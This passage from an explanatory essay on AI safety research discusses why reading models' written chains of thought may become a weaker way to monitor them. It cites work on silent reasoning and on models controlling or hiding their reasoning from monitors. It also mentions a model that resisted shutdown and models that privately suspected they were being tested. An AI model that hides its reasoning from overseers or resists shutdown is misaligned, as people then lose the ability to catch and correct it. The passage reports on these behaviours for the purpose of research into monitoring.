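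### Written reasoning that reveals less

Lindsey's other reason for urgency is that reading what models write may become a less effective way to monitor them. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers check it for signs of bad intentions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a promising but fragile opportunity, warning that some misbehaviour would escape notice and that developers' choices could make the reasoning less informative.

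There are now signs of this in leading models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for causes with two indirect measures:

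- **Reasoning without a chain of thought:** The more a model can work out silently, the less it needs to write down. This ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture.
- **Control over the chain of thought:** A model that can control what its reasoning looks like may be able to keep things out of it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase this control.

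OpenAI calls both measures imperfect because a model that can hide its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so. It still concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

This strengthens the case for looking inside models, but it doesn't favour starting at the top or the bottom. Researchers can use a probe to monitor for a known kind of deception, while a natural language autoencoder can suggest possibilities that nobody listed in advance, as it did when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unspoken suspicions of being tested. Simple methods will also work less often. Researchers drew their explanation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown from its chain of thought, and they would have needed a different investigation if the model had reached the same decision without writing out its reasoning.

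The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It needs no labels or monitor, so it avoids teaching the model to fool a particular monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The training also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses from models without this problem. But a chain of thought can be informative about an answer without explaining it, as when a model writes only "I will answer Canberra" and then does so.
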